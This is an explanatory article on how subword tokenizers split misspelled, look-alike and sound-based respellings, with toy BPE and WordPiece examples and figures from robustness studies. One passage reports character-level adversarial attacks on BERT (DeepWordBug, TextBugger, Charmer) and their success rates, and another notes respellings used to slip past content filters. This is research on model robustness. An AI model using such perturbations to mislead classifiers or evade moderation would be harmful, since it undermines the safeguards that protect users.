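# How misspellings and sound-based respellings affect language models that read subword tokens

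## What are subword tokens and text perturbations?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most current models read text as a sequence of tokens and write by predicting one token after another. Each token is an entry in a fixed list, called the vocabulary, and has its own number. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens and passes their numbers to the model. Most language models use a subword tokenizer, which gives common words their own tokens and splits the rest into pieces.

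This works well on edited prose, where each word has one usual spelling. But people also write "nigth", "nite" and "niiiight", which a human reader easily recognizes as "night". The tokenizer only matches strings of letters against its list, so each spelling can give the model a different sequence of numbers.

### Why models use pieces of words

Earlier neural systems used whole words as their units, but no word list can include every word. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) described how translation systems usually represented every word outside the list with a single symbol, "unk". Misspelled words are among the most likely to be missing, as *An Overview of Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out, and a longer list makes the model bigger without ever covering all of them. The placeholder is also useless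 in text that a model generates, and it discards whatever a new word's form might have revealed. According to *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), leaving out rare words is not feasible at all in languages with many inflected forms.

Single characters avoid the problem, since a few thousand of them cover nearly any text, but they make the sequences very long. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, put numbers on the trade-off with the German half of a translation corpus:

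- Cut into words, the corpus came to 100 million tokens of 1.75 million different kinds, and a separate test text still contained 1,079 unknown tokens.
- Cut into characters, it needed only 3,000 kinds and left nothing unknown, but it grew to 550 million tokens.
- Cut into subwords, it came to 112 million tokens of 63,000 kinds, again with nothing unknown.

Subwords removed the unknown tokens and made sequences about 12 percent longer, whereas splitting text into characters made them 450 percent longer. Longer sequences slow down both training and use. Subwords also improved the translation of rare words from English to German. The F1 score for these words (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 41.8 percent with subwords and 36.8 percent with a word-level system that had a dictionary to fall back on.

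Vocabulary size is a design choice. A larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens for the same text, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows for English web pages, but the model must learn each extra token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen tokenizers whose vocabularies range from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

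Most subword tokenizers use one of three algorithms, each of which builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text. Most tokenizers first split that sample at spaces and punctuation. No token can span a split, so "New York" usually takes at least two tokens.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a method of data compression, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to words. It starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the sample and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a sample that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times and "bun" 4 times. The pair "p" and "u" occurs 17 times, more than any other, so "pu" becomes a token. The next merge joins "pu" and "n", which is now the most frequent pair, with 12 occurrences. To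 split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. In an example from Sennrich and colleagues, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

WordPiece, the algorithm behind Google's BERT model, also merges upwards from characters but chooses the pairs differently. It merges the symbols A and B that have the highest value of

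$$\frac{P(AB)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

where P is the share of the sample that a symbol or pair makes up. A pair therefore scores well if its parts seldom occur apart, however common or rare it is. (In the four-word sample above all five pairs tie, because each of the other letters only ever appears next to "u".) Splitting a word is different too. WordPiece takes the longest token that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on to the end. Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, use a toy vocabulary with "a" and "abcdx" for the start of a word and "b", "c", "cdy" and "dz" for its continuation. The string "abcdz" comes out as "a", "b", "c", "dz".

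Unigram works in the opposite direction, from large to small. As Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, describes it, the algorithm begins with far too many candidates, typically all characters plus the most frequent longer strings, and estimates a probability for each. It then works out how much worse the vocabulary would fit the sample without each candidate, discards the least useful (a fifth of them, say), and repeats. Single characters always stay. The probability of a split is simply the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

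$$P(x_1,\dots,x_M)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}p(x_i)$$

and the tokenizer picks the split with the highest product. Suppose "night" has a probability of 0.0002, and "ni" and "ght" have 0.001 each. The whole word wins, with 0.0002 against 0.000001.

All three algorithms normally split a given string the same way each time. This split is the string's canonical tokenization, but the same vocabulary would allow many others. Kudo lists five ways to split "Hello World", including one with the token numbers 13586, 137, 255 and another with 320, 7363, 255. Both spell the same text, but a translation model handles them as completely different inputs.

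### From token number to vector

The model uses a token's number to look up a row in its embedding table, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The number has no other meaning, so tokens 137 and 138 may be unrelated despite being next to each other in the list. The row is the token's vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of values, which the rest of the network uses in its computations. The rows usually start with random values. Training then adjusts them, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors.

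The model looks up a vector for each token without using the token's spelling. BERT's English vocabulary has one token for "quality" and splits "qualification" into three, none of which is the token for "quality". *Beyond Subtokens* (2026) points out that nothing in such an input marks the two words as similar. Two spellings of one word, such as "night" and "nite", also start with unrelated vectors, which can become similar only through training, when the model sees both spellings in the same kinds of sentence.

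This may well happen for frequent errors. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", which is more likely to have its own token in a tokenizer trained on web pages than in one trained on carefully edited text. A typo common enough to get its own token also gives the model many examples to learn from. A misspelling that occurs only a handful of times has neither advantage.

Models learn something about the letters inside their tokens, but how much is less clear. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which larger models were better at predicting which characters a token contains. It also reports that models remain fragile when a task requires them to insert or reorder characters. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), researchers tried to predict a token's letters from its vector. A linear classifier, the simplest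 kind, could not do it, so they had to use a more flexible one. Any spelling information in the vector is therefore not simple to extract. One proposal, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), adds spelling information directly by averaging the usual vector with a second one computed from the first 16 bytes of the token's spelling.

### Text outside the vocabulary

An out-of-vocabulary word is a word with no token of its own. Tokenizers handle such words differently, and the differences matter a great deal for misspellings.

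The harshest way to handle an unfamiliar word is to replace it with the unknown token, the descendant of the old "unk" symbol. Every word replaced this way gets the same vector, so the model can only guess the word from its context. Some subword tokenizers still use the unknown token. In WordPiece, if any part of a word matches nothing in the vocabulary, the whole word becomes the unknown token. For example, the toy vocabulary of Song and colleagues has no piece for a final "d", so all of "abcd" is replaced even though its first three letters match. Rare characters are the usual cause. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) kept only about 500 basic characters for Western languages and mapped all others to an unknown character. The tokenizer of Google's T5 model cannot represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

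A tokenizer normally splits a word that is not in its vocabulary into smaller pieces, which keeps all the letters. It can always do this if the vocabulary contains every character in the word. An ordinary typing error in English only rearranges, adds or removes letters that the vocabulary already has, so it produces different pieces, often more of them, and hardly ever an unknown token.

Byte fallback uses bytes to represent characters that the vocabulary lacks. UTF-8, the standard encoding, stores each character as one to four bytes, and a byte can take only 256 values, so a tokenizer that reserves a token for each value can represent any character. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which the Chinese character 中 becomes three byte tokens. This preserves the information but makes the sequence longer. A setting called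 character coverage determines which characters are represented as bytes. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), it is usually about 0.9995, which means that the vocabulary covers 99.95 percent of the characters in the sample and leaves the rest to bytes.

Some tokenizers go further and run BPE on bytes from the start, so they have no gap to fall back from. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, sorted the major model families by type. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama 3 are byte-level, while Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Google's Gemma 1 to 3 use byte fallback. In all of these, whatever harm a misspelling does must come from unfamiliar pieces, because the tokenizer never has to resort to an unknown token. (Models that read nothing but characters or bytes are a separate design.)

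### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to a text that preserves its intended meaning. Researchers also use the terms "noise", "typo" and "misspelling". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, found no agreed definition of any of them. Some sociolinguists object to the word "misspelling" because it implies that the writer failed to use the correct form. They prefer "spelling variation", which also covers pairs such as "labor" and "labour".

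A character-level perturbation inserts, deletes, substitutes or swaps letters or symbols in a word, or replaces them with look-alike characters. A phonetic perturbation changes a word's spelling but keeps its sound the same or nearly the same. The two overlap, since any respelling changes letters, but a reader can recover the original word from a phonetic perturbation by saying it aloud.

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. For example, "night" and "light" differ in their first phoneme. "Night" has five letters but three phonemes: the "n", the vowel and the "t". "Nite" has the same three phonemes, and so does "knight", which is a homophone of "night", a different word that sounds the same.

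The standard measure of difference between strings of letters is edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The distance from "night" to "nite" is 3 (delete "g", delete "h", add "e"). Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as 2 edits under this definition, although some variants count it as 1.

| Change | "night" becomes | Kind | Edit distance |
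|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slip (neighbouring key) | nighr | character-level | 1 |
| Swapped letters | nigth | character-level | 2 |
| Scanning error | niqht | character-level | 1 |
| Look-alike character (Cyrillic "і") | nіght | character-level | 1 |
| Repeated letter | niiiight | character-level | 3 |
| Sound-alike respelling | nite | phonetic | 3 |
| Homophone | knight | phonetic | 1 |

Edit distance is a poor guide to how a change affects a reader. "Nite" is further from "night" than "nighr" is, yet it is easier to say. Swapping a Latin letter for a Cyrillic look-alike is invisible on the page, but the two letters have different bytes, so the tokens differ as well. The homophone "knight" is correctly spelled and may well have its own token, so the error is detectable only from the surrounding sentence.

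Experiments also differ in where their perturbations come from. Sperduti and Moreo separate natural misspellings, found in real text, from synthetic ones that a program generates, for example by swapping or scrambling letters. Hybrid misspellings are errors that people made in real text and that researchers then insert into clean sentences. Synthetic errors are easy to generate and control, but the program's author chooses the mix of errors, so a model's loss of accuracy on random swaps is not a direct measure of its loss on what people type.

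Finally, text changes can be accidental or deliberate. Accidental changes come from a slip of the finger, a gap in knowledge or a bad scan. Deliberate ones may add emphasis, as in "wooow", signal a dialect or group membership, or get a message past a spam filter or content moderation system. The tokenizer receives the same string "nite" whether it is a child's mistake or a deliberate spelling on a shop sign. Intention still matters for testing, because someone who wants to evade a filter can keep trying spellings until one works, so the average effect of accidental errors may understate that risk.

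## What happens to a word's tokens when its letters change?

Swapping the last two letters of "doctor" gives "doctro", an ordinary typo. The table below shows the merges of a very small byte-pair encoding tokenizer applied, in order, to both spellings. The tokenizer's vocabulary has eleven entries: the letters c, d, o, r and t, and six longer tokens learned by merging.

| Step | Merge | "doctor" | "doctro" |
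|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |
| 1 | o + r → or | d, o, c, t, or | does not fit |
| 2 | d + o → do | do, c, t, or | do, c, t, r, o |
| 3 | c + t → ct | do, ct, or | do, ct, r, o |
| 4 | r + o → ro | does not fit | do, ct, ro |
| 5 | ct + or → ctor | do, ctor | does not fit |
| 6 | do + ctor → doctor | doctor | does not fit |

"Doctor" becomes one token and "doctro" becomes three. The error blocks the first merge, because no "o" in "doctro" comes directly before an "r". Merges 5 and 6 then fail too, since "ctor" is built from "or" and "doctor" is built from "ctor". The swap also allows merge 4, which the correct spelling never uses. If the letters are numbered 1 to 5 and the merged tokens 6 to 11, the model receives 11 for "doctor" and 7, 8, 9 for "doctro".

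WordPiece splits a word by repeatedly taking the longest matching vocabulary entry, rather than by applying merges, so a misspelling can make it fall back on a shorter entry. It writes ## in front of tokens that continue a word, so "tor" and "##tor" are separate entries with separate vectors. Suppose its vocabulary contains "doctor", "doc", "do", "##tor" and "##tro", plus the five letters in both forms. The tokenizer keeps "doctor" as one token because the whole word is an entry. For "doctro", it tries "doctro", "doctr" and "doct", finds none of them, and takes "doc". The remaining letters match "##tro", so the result is "doc", "##tro".

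Since WordPiece works from left to right, an early error tends to disrupt the tokens more than a late one. With the same vocabulary, "doctorr" becomes "doctor", "##r", which preserves the original token, while "dcotor" becomes "d", "##c", "##o", "##tor". Position also matters in the byte-pair example, where "doctorr" takes two tokens and "dcotor" takes five.

Real vocabularies are thousands of times larger, but they behave the same way. Altıntaş and colleagues list how these tokenizers split both spellings: Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT), Meta's Llama 3.2, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Cohere's Aya, Mistral's Tekken and Comma, from a project that trains on openly licensed text. All of them use byte-pair encoding except mBERT, which uses WordPiece.

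| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc, ##tro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| Aya | doctor | doct, ro |
| Tekken | doctor | doct, ro |
| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro |

The two spellings share no tokens in any of the six. Comma is the only one without a single token for "doctor", and it splits both spellings into two tokens.

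A misspelling can even split into better pieces than the correct word. The Turkish word "saatteki" contains the root "saat" ("hour"), but the tokenizers of Gemma 2 and BLOOM, a multilingual open model, split it into "sa", "atte", and "ki", which cuts through the root. They split the misspelling "saatdeki" into "saat", "de", and "ki", which are the word's actual parts. This can happen because tokenizers split even correctly spelled words by frequency rather than grammar.

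### A character outside the vocabulary

The errors so far only rearrange or repeat letters that the toy vocabularies contain. Suppose someone types "doctør". The toy WordPiece tokenizer matches "doc", then "##t", and then needs a token for the text starting at ø. It has neither "##ør" nor "##ø", so it discards the pieces it has already matched and replaces the whole word with the unknown token.

WordPiece is certain to avoid unknown tokens only if its vocabulary has every character both as the start of a word and as a continuation, which is marked with "##". In Song and colleagues' toy example, "abcd" became an unknown token because the vocabulary lacked "##d". Having a plain "d" would not have helped.

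A byte-level tokenizer cannot fail in this way. UTF-8 stores ø as two bytes, 195 and 184. If the toy byte-pair tokenizer starts from all 256 bytes instead of five letters, and keeps its six merges, it splits "doctør" into five tokens: "do", "ct", 195, 184 and "r". The correct spelling is a single token. The model may not interpret these five tokens well, but they preserve every letter.

Byte-pair encoding on characters, without byte fallback, falls between these two. It typically replaces only the ø with an unknown token and keeps "do", "ct" and "r", so it loses one letter, whereas WordPiece loses the whole word.

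A tokenizer listed as having byte fallback can still produce unknown tokens, so its behavior is worth checking directly. Altıntaş and colleagues list XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, as having byte fallback in their overview of fourteen tokenizers. But when they replaced the word "Japan" with the Japanese flag emoji, XGLM's tokenizer produced unknown tokens, as did mBERT's. Gemma 2, GPT-4o and several others split the flag into two tokens for the regional letters J and P, and Aya has a single token for it.

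### Three outcomes

A changed spelling can reach the model as an unknown token, as unfamiliar fragments, or as fragments that are common words with other meanings. What information about the original word survives depends on which of these happens.

**The unknown token** erases the word, and two unknown words in one sentence are indistinguishable except by position.

**Unfamiliar fragments** keep all the letters but spread them over a combination of pieces that was rare in the model's training data. BERT's tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but splits the misspelling "bosfon" into "bo", "##sf", "##on", in an example from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), researchers deliberately split single-token words of more than four letters into two to five tokens by making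 one random change to each. "Development" without its "p" became "de", "vel", "oment".

Some fragments are unfamiliar to the model because byte-pair encoding creates them only as intermediate steps toward longer tokens. In the toy tokenizer above, "ctor" exists only as a step in building "doctor". It almost never appears as a separate token in correctly spelled text, so the model is rarely trained on it, but a misspelling can produce such a token. Some variants of the algorithm remove these intermediate tokens.

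A typo that splits a word into common words with other meanings may do more harm than one that produces meaningless pieces, because the common words have well-trained vectors that represent those other meanings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps "young" as a single token but splits the typo "youneg" into "you" and "neg". BERT's tokenizer splits "rathee", a slip for "rather", into "rat" and "##hee", and "natuee", for "nature", into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, blame such splits for BERT's loss of accuracy on misspelled text. They note that "nat" is itself a word, for a supporter of national independence, and that no combination of the three vectors will approximate "nature". Their explanation is plausible but rests on examples, as they did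 not compare errors that produce misleading words with errors that produce meaningless pieces.

A fragment that looks like a word is not always the same token as that word. Inserting an "f" into "development" can produce the pieces "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", but most tokenizers mark where a word begins or continues, so they give "elf" in the middle of a word and "elf" on its own different token IDs. In BERT, only the first piece of a word can be the same token as a separate word. The "rat" in "rathee" is the token for the animal, but a "##rat" later in a word would not be. Some older translation systems mark every piece except the last, so only the last piece can match a separate word. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017) scrambles "purchase" into "pchasure", which is split into "p", "cha" and "sure", and this "sure"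 is the same token as the ordinary word.

In the extreme case, a spelling error produces a single intact token for the wrong word. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of their 14 models, which differed only in their tokenizers, answered incorrectly. Both words have their own tokens, so the error didn't split the word into fragments.

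At the other extreme, some splits leave the word almost intact. mBERT splits the old spelling "capitall" into "capital" and "##l", so the right token is still present, followed by a stray letter.

### Do spelling errors produce more unknown tokens?

In a model that reads whole words, changing a word's letters can turn it into an unknown token. Heigold and colleagues show one sentence about a restaurant receipt before and after scrambling the letters inside its words. In whole-word units, 10 of its 30 words became unknown tokens, including "used", "meal", "total" and "check". In byte-pair units, the same scrambled sentence had no unknown tokens but contained fragments, such as "u", "es", "d" for "used".

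Experiments by Kumar and colleagues in 2020 show how the choice of tokenizer can bring back the old problem of words missing from the vocabulary. They replaced random characters in pairs of sentences with characters from neighbouring keys, then had BERT rate how similar the sentences in each pair were. They measured how well BERT's ratings correlated with human ratings. They then swapped BERT's WordPiece tokenizer for one that splits only at spaces, and separately for one that cuts words into strings of up to six letters, without changing BERT's vocabulary.

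| Text split into | No characters replaced | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece tokens | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Whole words | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Strings of up to six letters | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Both replacements did worse at every level of noise. The explanation that Kumar and colleagues give is that BERT's vocabulary contains hardly any misspelled words, and few arbitrary six-letter strings, so both splitters turn them into unknown tokens. They do not report counts, but one of their examples allows a count by hand. It is a line from a film review:

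- Clean: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature"
- With four typos: "that loves 8ts characters abd communicates something rathee beautiful about human natuee"

WordPiece gives 13 tokens for the clean line and 17 for the noisy one, and none of them is unknown. Its splits also reveal which whole words BERT's vocabulary lacks, because WordPiece would have used any word that was there. In the clean line, the only one missing is "communicates". In the noisy line "8ts", "rathee" and "natuee" are missing too. A splitter that works with whole words would thus give 1 unknown token out of 12 before the typos and 4 out of 12 after them. This also accounts for part of the gap on clean text in the table: even perfectly spelled words like "communicates" become unknown. (The fourth typo, "abd", happens to have its own token in BERT.)

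The trouble in these experiments arises because the program that splits the text produces pieces that the model's vocabulary lacks. Trained tokenizers can do this too. *Downstream Task-Oriented Neural Tokenizer Optimization with Vocabulary Restriction as Post Processing* (2023) compared three tokenizers by the share of their output that was missing from the model's vocabulary. The share was as high as 11.5 percent for a neural tokenizer that could cut words anywhere. It was almost zero for the other two, one of them a Unigram tokenizer, because they could only choose pieces from the vocabulary and so produced an unknown token only when they met an unknown character. *A Vocabulary-Free Multilingual Neural Tokenizer for End-to-End Task Learning* (2022) describes a neural tokenizer that replaced any piece missing from its vocabulary with the unknown token. Its results got worse as the share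 of misspelled words rose, which the paper attributes to this replacement.

A tougher test comes from adversarial attacks, programs that search for small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. If unknown tokens were the main route by which misspellings do harm, such a search ought to find them often. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, counted them. They ran eleven attacks, including two versions of their own method, Charmer, against BERT models for five language tasks and recorded how many of the attacked sentences contained at least one unknown token. Five of the attacks replace whole tokens and produced none. The results for the six that change characters were as follows (AG-News, SST-2, QNLI, MNLI and RTE are the standard test sets for the five tasks):

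| Attack | Attacked sentences with an unknown token |
|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0% on all five |
| The attack of Pruthi and colleagues | 0% on all five |
| CWBA | 0% on SST-2 and AG-News, the two where it has a result |
| Charmer | 10.8% on QNLI, 0% on the others |
| Charmer-Fast | 9.5% on QNLI, 0% on the others |
| TextBugger | 16.8% on RTE, 29.0% on SST-2, 31.7% on MNLI, 47.6% on AG-News, 49.9% on QNLI |

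TextBugger is the exception because it deliberately forces unknown tokens to mislead the model, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain. Charmer's result on QNLI arises because it only inserts characters that already occur in the test set it is attacking, and QNLI contains 233 different characters, including some that BERT cannot represent. The other four sets have between 55 and 82.

The attacks work without unknown tokens. DeepWordBug changed BERT's answer for 81 percent of the SST-2 sentences (short film reviews) without producing any unknown tokens. TextBugger's rate was 68 percent. TextBugger did better than DeepWordBug on three of the five test sets and worse on two, although the programs differ in more than their use of unknown tokens. In the cleanest comparison, which is within Charmer, fragments worked as well as unknown tokens. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed the unrepresentable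 characters from Charmer's alphabet on QNLI, its success rate stayed at 97.68 percent and the average number of edits it needed rose only from 1.94 to 1.95.

Unknown tokens are also rare in ordinary social media text. *Accenture at CheckThat! 2021* (2021), which describes a system for finding tweets worth fact-checking, reports their share of the test data in several languages. With BERT tokenizers, it was 0.2 percent for Turkish (11 of 5,073 tokens), 0.2 percent for Arabic (35 of 14,184) and 2.0 percent for Spanish (251 of 12,246). The tokenizers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, produced none in any language. These figures do not separate spelling errors from emoji and other unusual symbols, so they give only an upper limit on the share caused by misspellings.

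The claim that spelling errors multiply unknown tokens holds for models that read whole words and for systems whose splitter can produce pieces missing from the model's vocabulary. It also holds for WordPiece and other subword tokenizers without byte fallback when the new spelling contains a character they lack, such as an emoji or a rare look-alike. It does not hold for WordPiece on ordinary English typing errors, or for byte-level tokenizers, which most current models use and which by design never need an unknown token. An error can even remove an unknown token. Altıntaş and colleagues list an example in which mBERT gives the unknown token for the correct Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") but splits the misspelling "inekin" into "in" and "##ekin", because the misspelling replaces the difficult letter "ğ" with a plain "k".

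### Measuring the damage

Since unknown tokens are rare in modern systems, researchers need other ways to measure how much an error has disturbed the input. The film review above, as BERT's tokenizer splits it, can illustrate the four usual measures.

The **unknown-token rate** is the number of unknown tokens divided by the total number of tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead report the share of sentences with at least one unknown token, which is much higher for the same text because even a long sentence counts if it has one unknown token.

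**Tokens per word** is the number of tokens divided by the number of words separated by spaces. A value of 1 means every word is a single token, and the value rises as words are split into more tokens.

**Characters per token** is the number of characters in a text divided by the number of tokens, so it falls when words split into more tokens. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) calls it the compression rate and uses it as a proxy for the rate of out-of-vocabulary words, because the paper's subword vocabulary can represent any string of English characters and the actual rate is therefore zero however much the text is altered.

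**Token edit distance** is ordinary edit distance counted in tokens instead of letters. In the film review, the total is 8 edits. Changing "its" to "8" and "##ts" takes 2 edits; "and" to "abd" takes 1; "rather" to "rat" and "##hee" takes 2; and "nature" to "nat", "##ue" and "##e" takes 3.

| Measure | Clean line | Line with four typos |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-token rate | 0/13 = 0% | 0/17 = 0% |
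| Tokens per word | 13/12 = 1.08 | 17/12 = 1.42 |
| Characters per token (with spaces) | 88/13 = 6.8 | 88/17 = 5.2 |
| Token edit distance from the clean line | 0 | 8 |

The unknown-token rate misses all four typos. The two ratios detect three of them but not "abd", because "abd" and "and" are each one token. They would also miss the change to "doctor" in the Comma tokenizer, which replaces two tokens with two others. Only token edit distance detects every change, but it requires the clean text for comparison, so it can be used in experiments but not in a deployed system.

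The ratios also respond only to changes inside words. When Clouâtre and colleagues shuffled whole words, the number of characters per token stayed the same, although the sentences no longer made sense. The number fell, along with the models' scores, when they moved individual letters. The ratio is therefore a usable measure of spelling damage, but only when compared with its value for the clean text, because it can differ greatly between languages and tokenizers even when the text has no errors.

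Four wrong letters led to 8 token edits in the film review, or 2 per letter. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found 2.7 to 3.7 token edits per randomly replaced character across five tokenizers. Deleting a whole word caused only 1.0 to 1.7 edits. At equal rates of corruption, character errors disturbed the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletions did.

These counts don't reflect which tokens an error produces, and that can matter more than how many there are. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) on 100 school mathematics problems with one word in ten affected, and measured fragmentation and accuracy for several kinds of error.

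| Kind of error | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 95% |
| Homophones, as in speech recognition | 0.000 | 93% |
| Neighbouring key | 0.035 | 90% |
| Swapped letters | 0.048 | 79% |
| Scanning errors | 0.061 | 91% |

Scanning errors broke up the words most, but only swapped letters caused a large drop in accuracy, of 16 points. When scanning errors affected twice as many words, fragmentation rose to 0.154, but accuracy was still 93 percent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to scanning errors breaking words into familiar pieces, while swaps break them into unfamiliar ones. With 100 problems, differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the drop for swapped letters is too large for that.

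Comparing the tokens' vectors comes closer to capturing this. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2022 study by Benamar and colleagues of two French versions of BERT. The study paired 100 real misspellings from each of three collections of text with the correct words, and measured the cosine similarity between the tokens of each pair, which is 100 percent when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 39 percent for medical texts, 27 percent for emails and 19 percent for legal texts.

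## How do sound-based respellings differ from typing errors?

Someone who types "nighr" usually knows how to spell "night" but has hit the wrong key, so the form of the error depends on the keyboard. Someone who types "nite" has spelled the word as it sounds, from habit, by choice or because they don't know the usual spelling.

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) notes that people who spell by ear tend to make errors that follow patterns, which their native language can influence. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* gives the example of "memerys" for "memories". The two spellings sound nearly the same but are three edits apart, more than in most typing errors.

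### Where the respellings come from

Many sound-based respellings are deliberate, unlike typing errors. People write "tonite" and "thru" in messages because the short forms are quick and friendly. Others respell a word to disguise it, hoping that readers will recognize it by sound and filters will miss it. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a collection of coded language from Chinese online reviews, includes a harmless example, "rmb", the initials of *ren min bi*, for the Chinese currency. Chinese writers also replace words with homophones, which *Automatically Generating Chinese Homophone Words to Probe Machine Translation Estimation Systems* (2025) describes as a common way of making internet slang.

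Languages that people write in a borrowed alphabet are a much larger source of sound-based respellings. Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but many speakers type it in Latin letters, which is called romanization. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83 percent of the Hindi messages and 73 percent of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. No authority fixes the spelling, so people write words by pronunciation, as *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) explains, and one phrase takes several forms. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) gives the example of the Hindi word for "yes", which can be "haan", "haa" or "ha". *MIPE* (2021), which deals with text that mixes Hindi and English, observes that most such variants add, drop or replace letters while the sound stays almost the same. None of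 these variants is the correct form, so it isn't clear which spelling to measure edit distance from.

In Chinese and Japanese, a typing error can also produce a word that sounds like the intended one, because most people type these languages by sound. A Chinese user enters Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, and a program called an input method editor offers a list of words with that pronunciation. The user can get the Pinyin wrong, or get it right and pick the wrong word. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected realistic errors of both kinds for *READIN* by asking people to retype Chinese test questions quickly and without corrections. In a sample of 240 results, 56 percent of the errors came from picking the wrong word and 44 percent from wrong Pinyin.

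When people typing Chinese by pronunciation end up with the wrong word, it is not always a true homophone of the word they meant. One person typed "licheng" for 里程 ("mileage") and picked 历程 ("course of events"), which differs only in tone, and people don't type tones. Another used a common shortcut and typed only the initials "yjl" for *yao jin li* ("must do one's best"). The program turned this into *yao ji liang* ("dosage"), which has the same initials but a different sound.

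Japanese input works similarly. The user types Latin letters, and the program converts them into kana, the Japanese syllable signs, and then, where appropriate, into kanji, the characters Japanese took from Chinese. The letters "kikaigakushuu" should give 機械学習 ("machine learning") but can also give 機会学習, which starts with the word for "opportunity".

### What the tokenizer makes of them

A tokenizer works on written symbols and has no information about sound. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) found that tokens sometimes coincide with syllables or sounds but do not systematically follow pronunciation. The Polish word "chleb" ("bread") ends in a "p" sound, but the tokenizers kept the written "b" and split the word into "ch" + "leb" or "ch" + "le" + "b". Someone who wrote "chlep" by ear would change the tokens without changing the pronunciation.

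We can use a toy WordPiece vocabulary to compare the three kinds of change from the first section. It contains "night", "knight", "ni", "##gh" and "##te", plus every letter both as the start of a word and as a continuation.

| Spelling | Kind of change | Letter edits from "night" | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| night | none | 0 | night |
| nighr | neighbouring key | 1 | ni, ##gh, ##r |
| nite | sound-alike respelling | 3 | ni, ##te |
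| knight | homophone | 1 | knight |

The respelling changes more letters than the typing error but splits the word into fewer tokens. With a different vocabulary, the respelling could easily produce more tokens than the typing error, because the split depends on which pieces the vocabulary contains.

A homophone is harder to detect than a typing error. If "knight" replaces "night", the error produces no unknown tokens or fragmentation, because "knight" is a single token. The number of characters per token rises from five to six, as it would if the text had become easier. Chinese homophones are similarly hard to detect in BERT's Chinese version, which treats each character as a token, so writing 历程 for 里程 replaces one ordinary token with another.

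Tokenizers split romanized words into pieces more often. *Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* (2026) shows that multilingual BERT splits the Hindi verb "likhna" ("to write") into "li", "##kh" and "##na". The paper argues that subword pieces help with variants such as "shukriya" and "shukria" ("thank you"), because similar spellings can share tokens. Variants share tokens only if the tokenizer cuts both words in the same places.

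*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared the same text in native and Latin script for eight Indian languages. The romanized version needed 1.84 times as many tokens per word on average. Tamil was the worst case, with 2.3 tokens per word in its own script and 6.0 in Latin letters. A program romanized the text by a fixed scheme, so these figures measure the effect of changing the script but not of the varied spellings people type.

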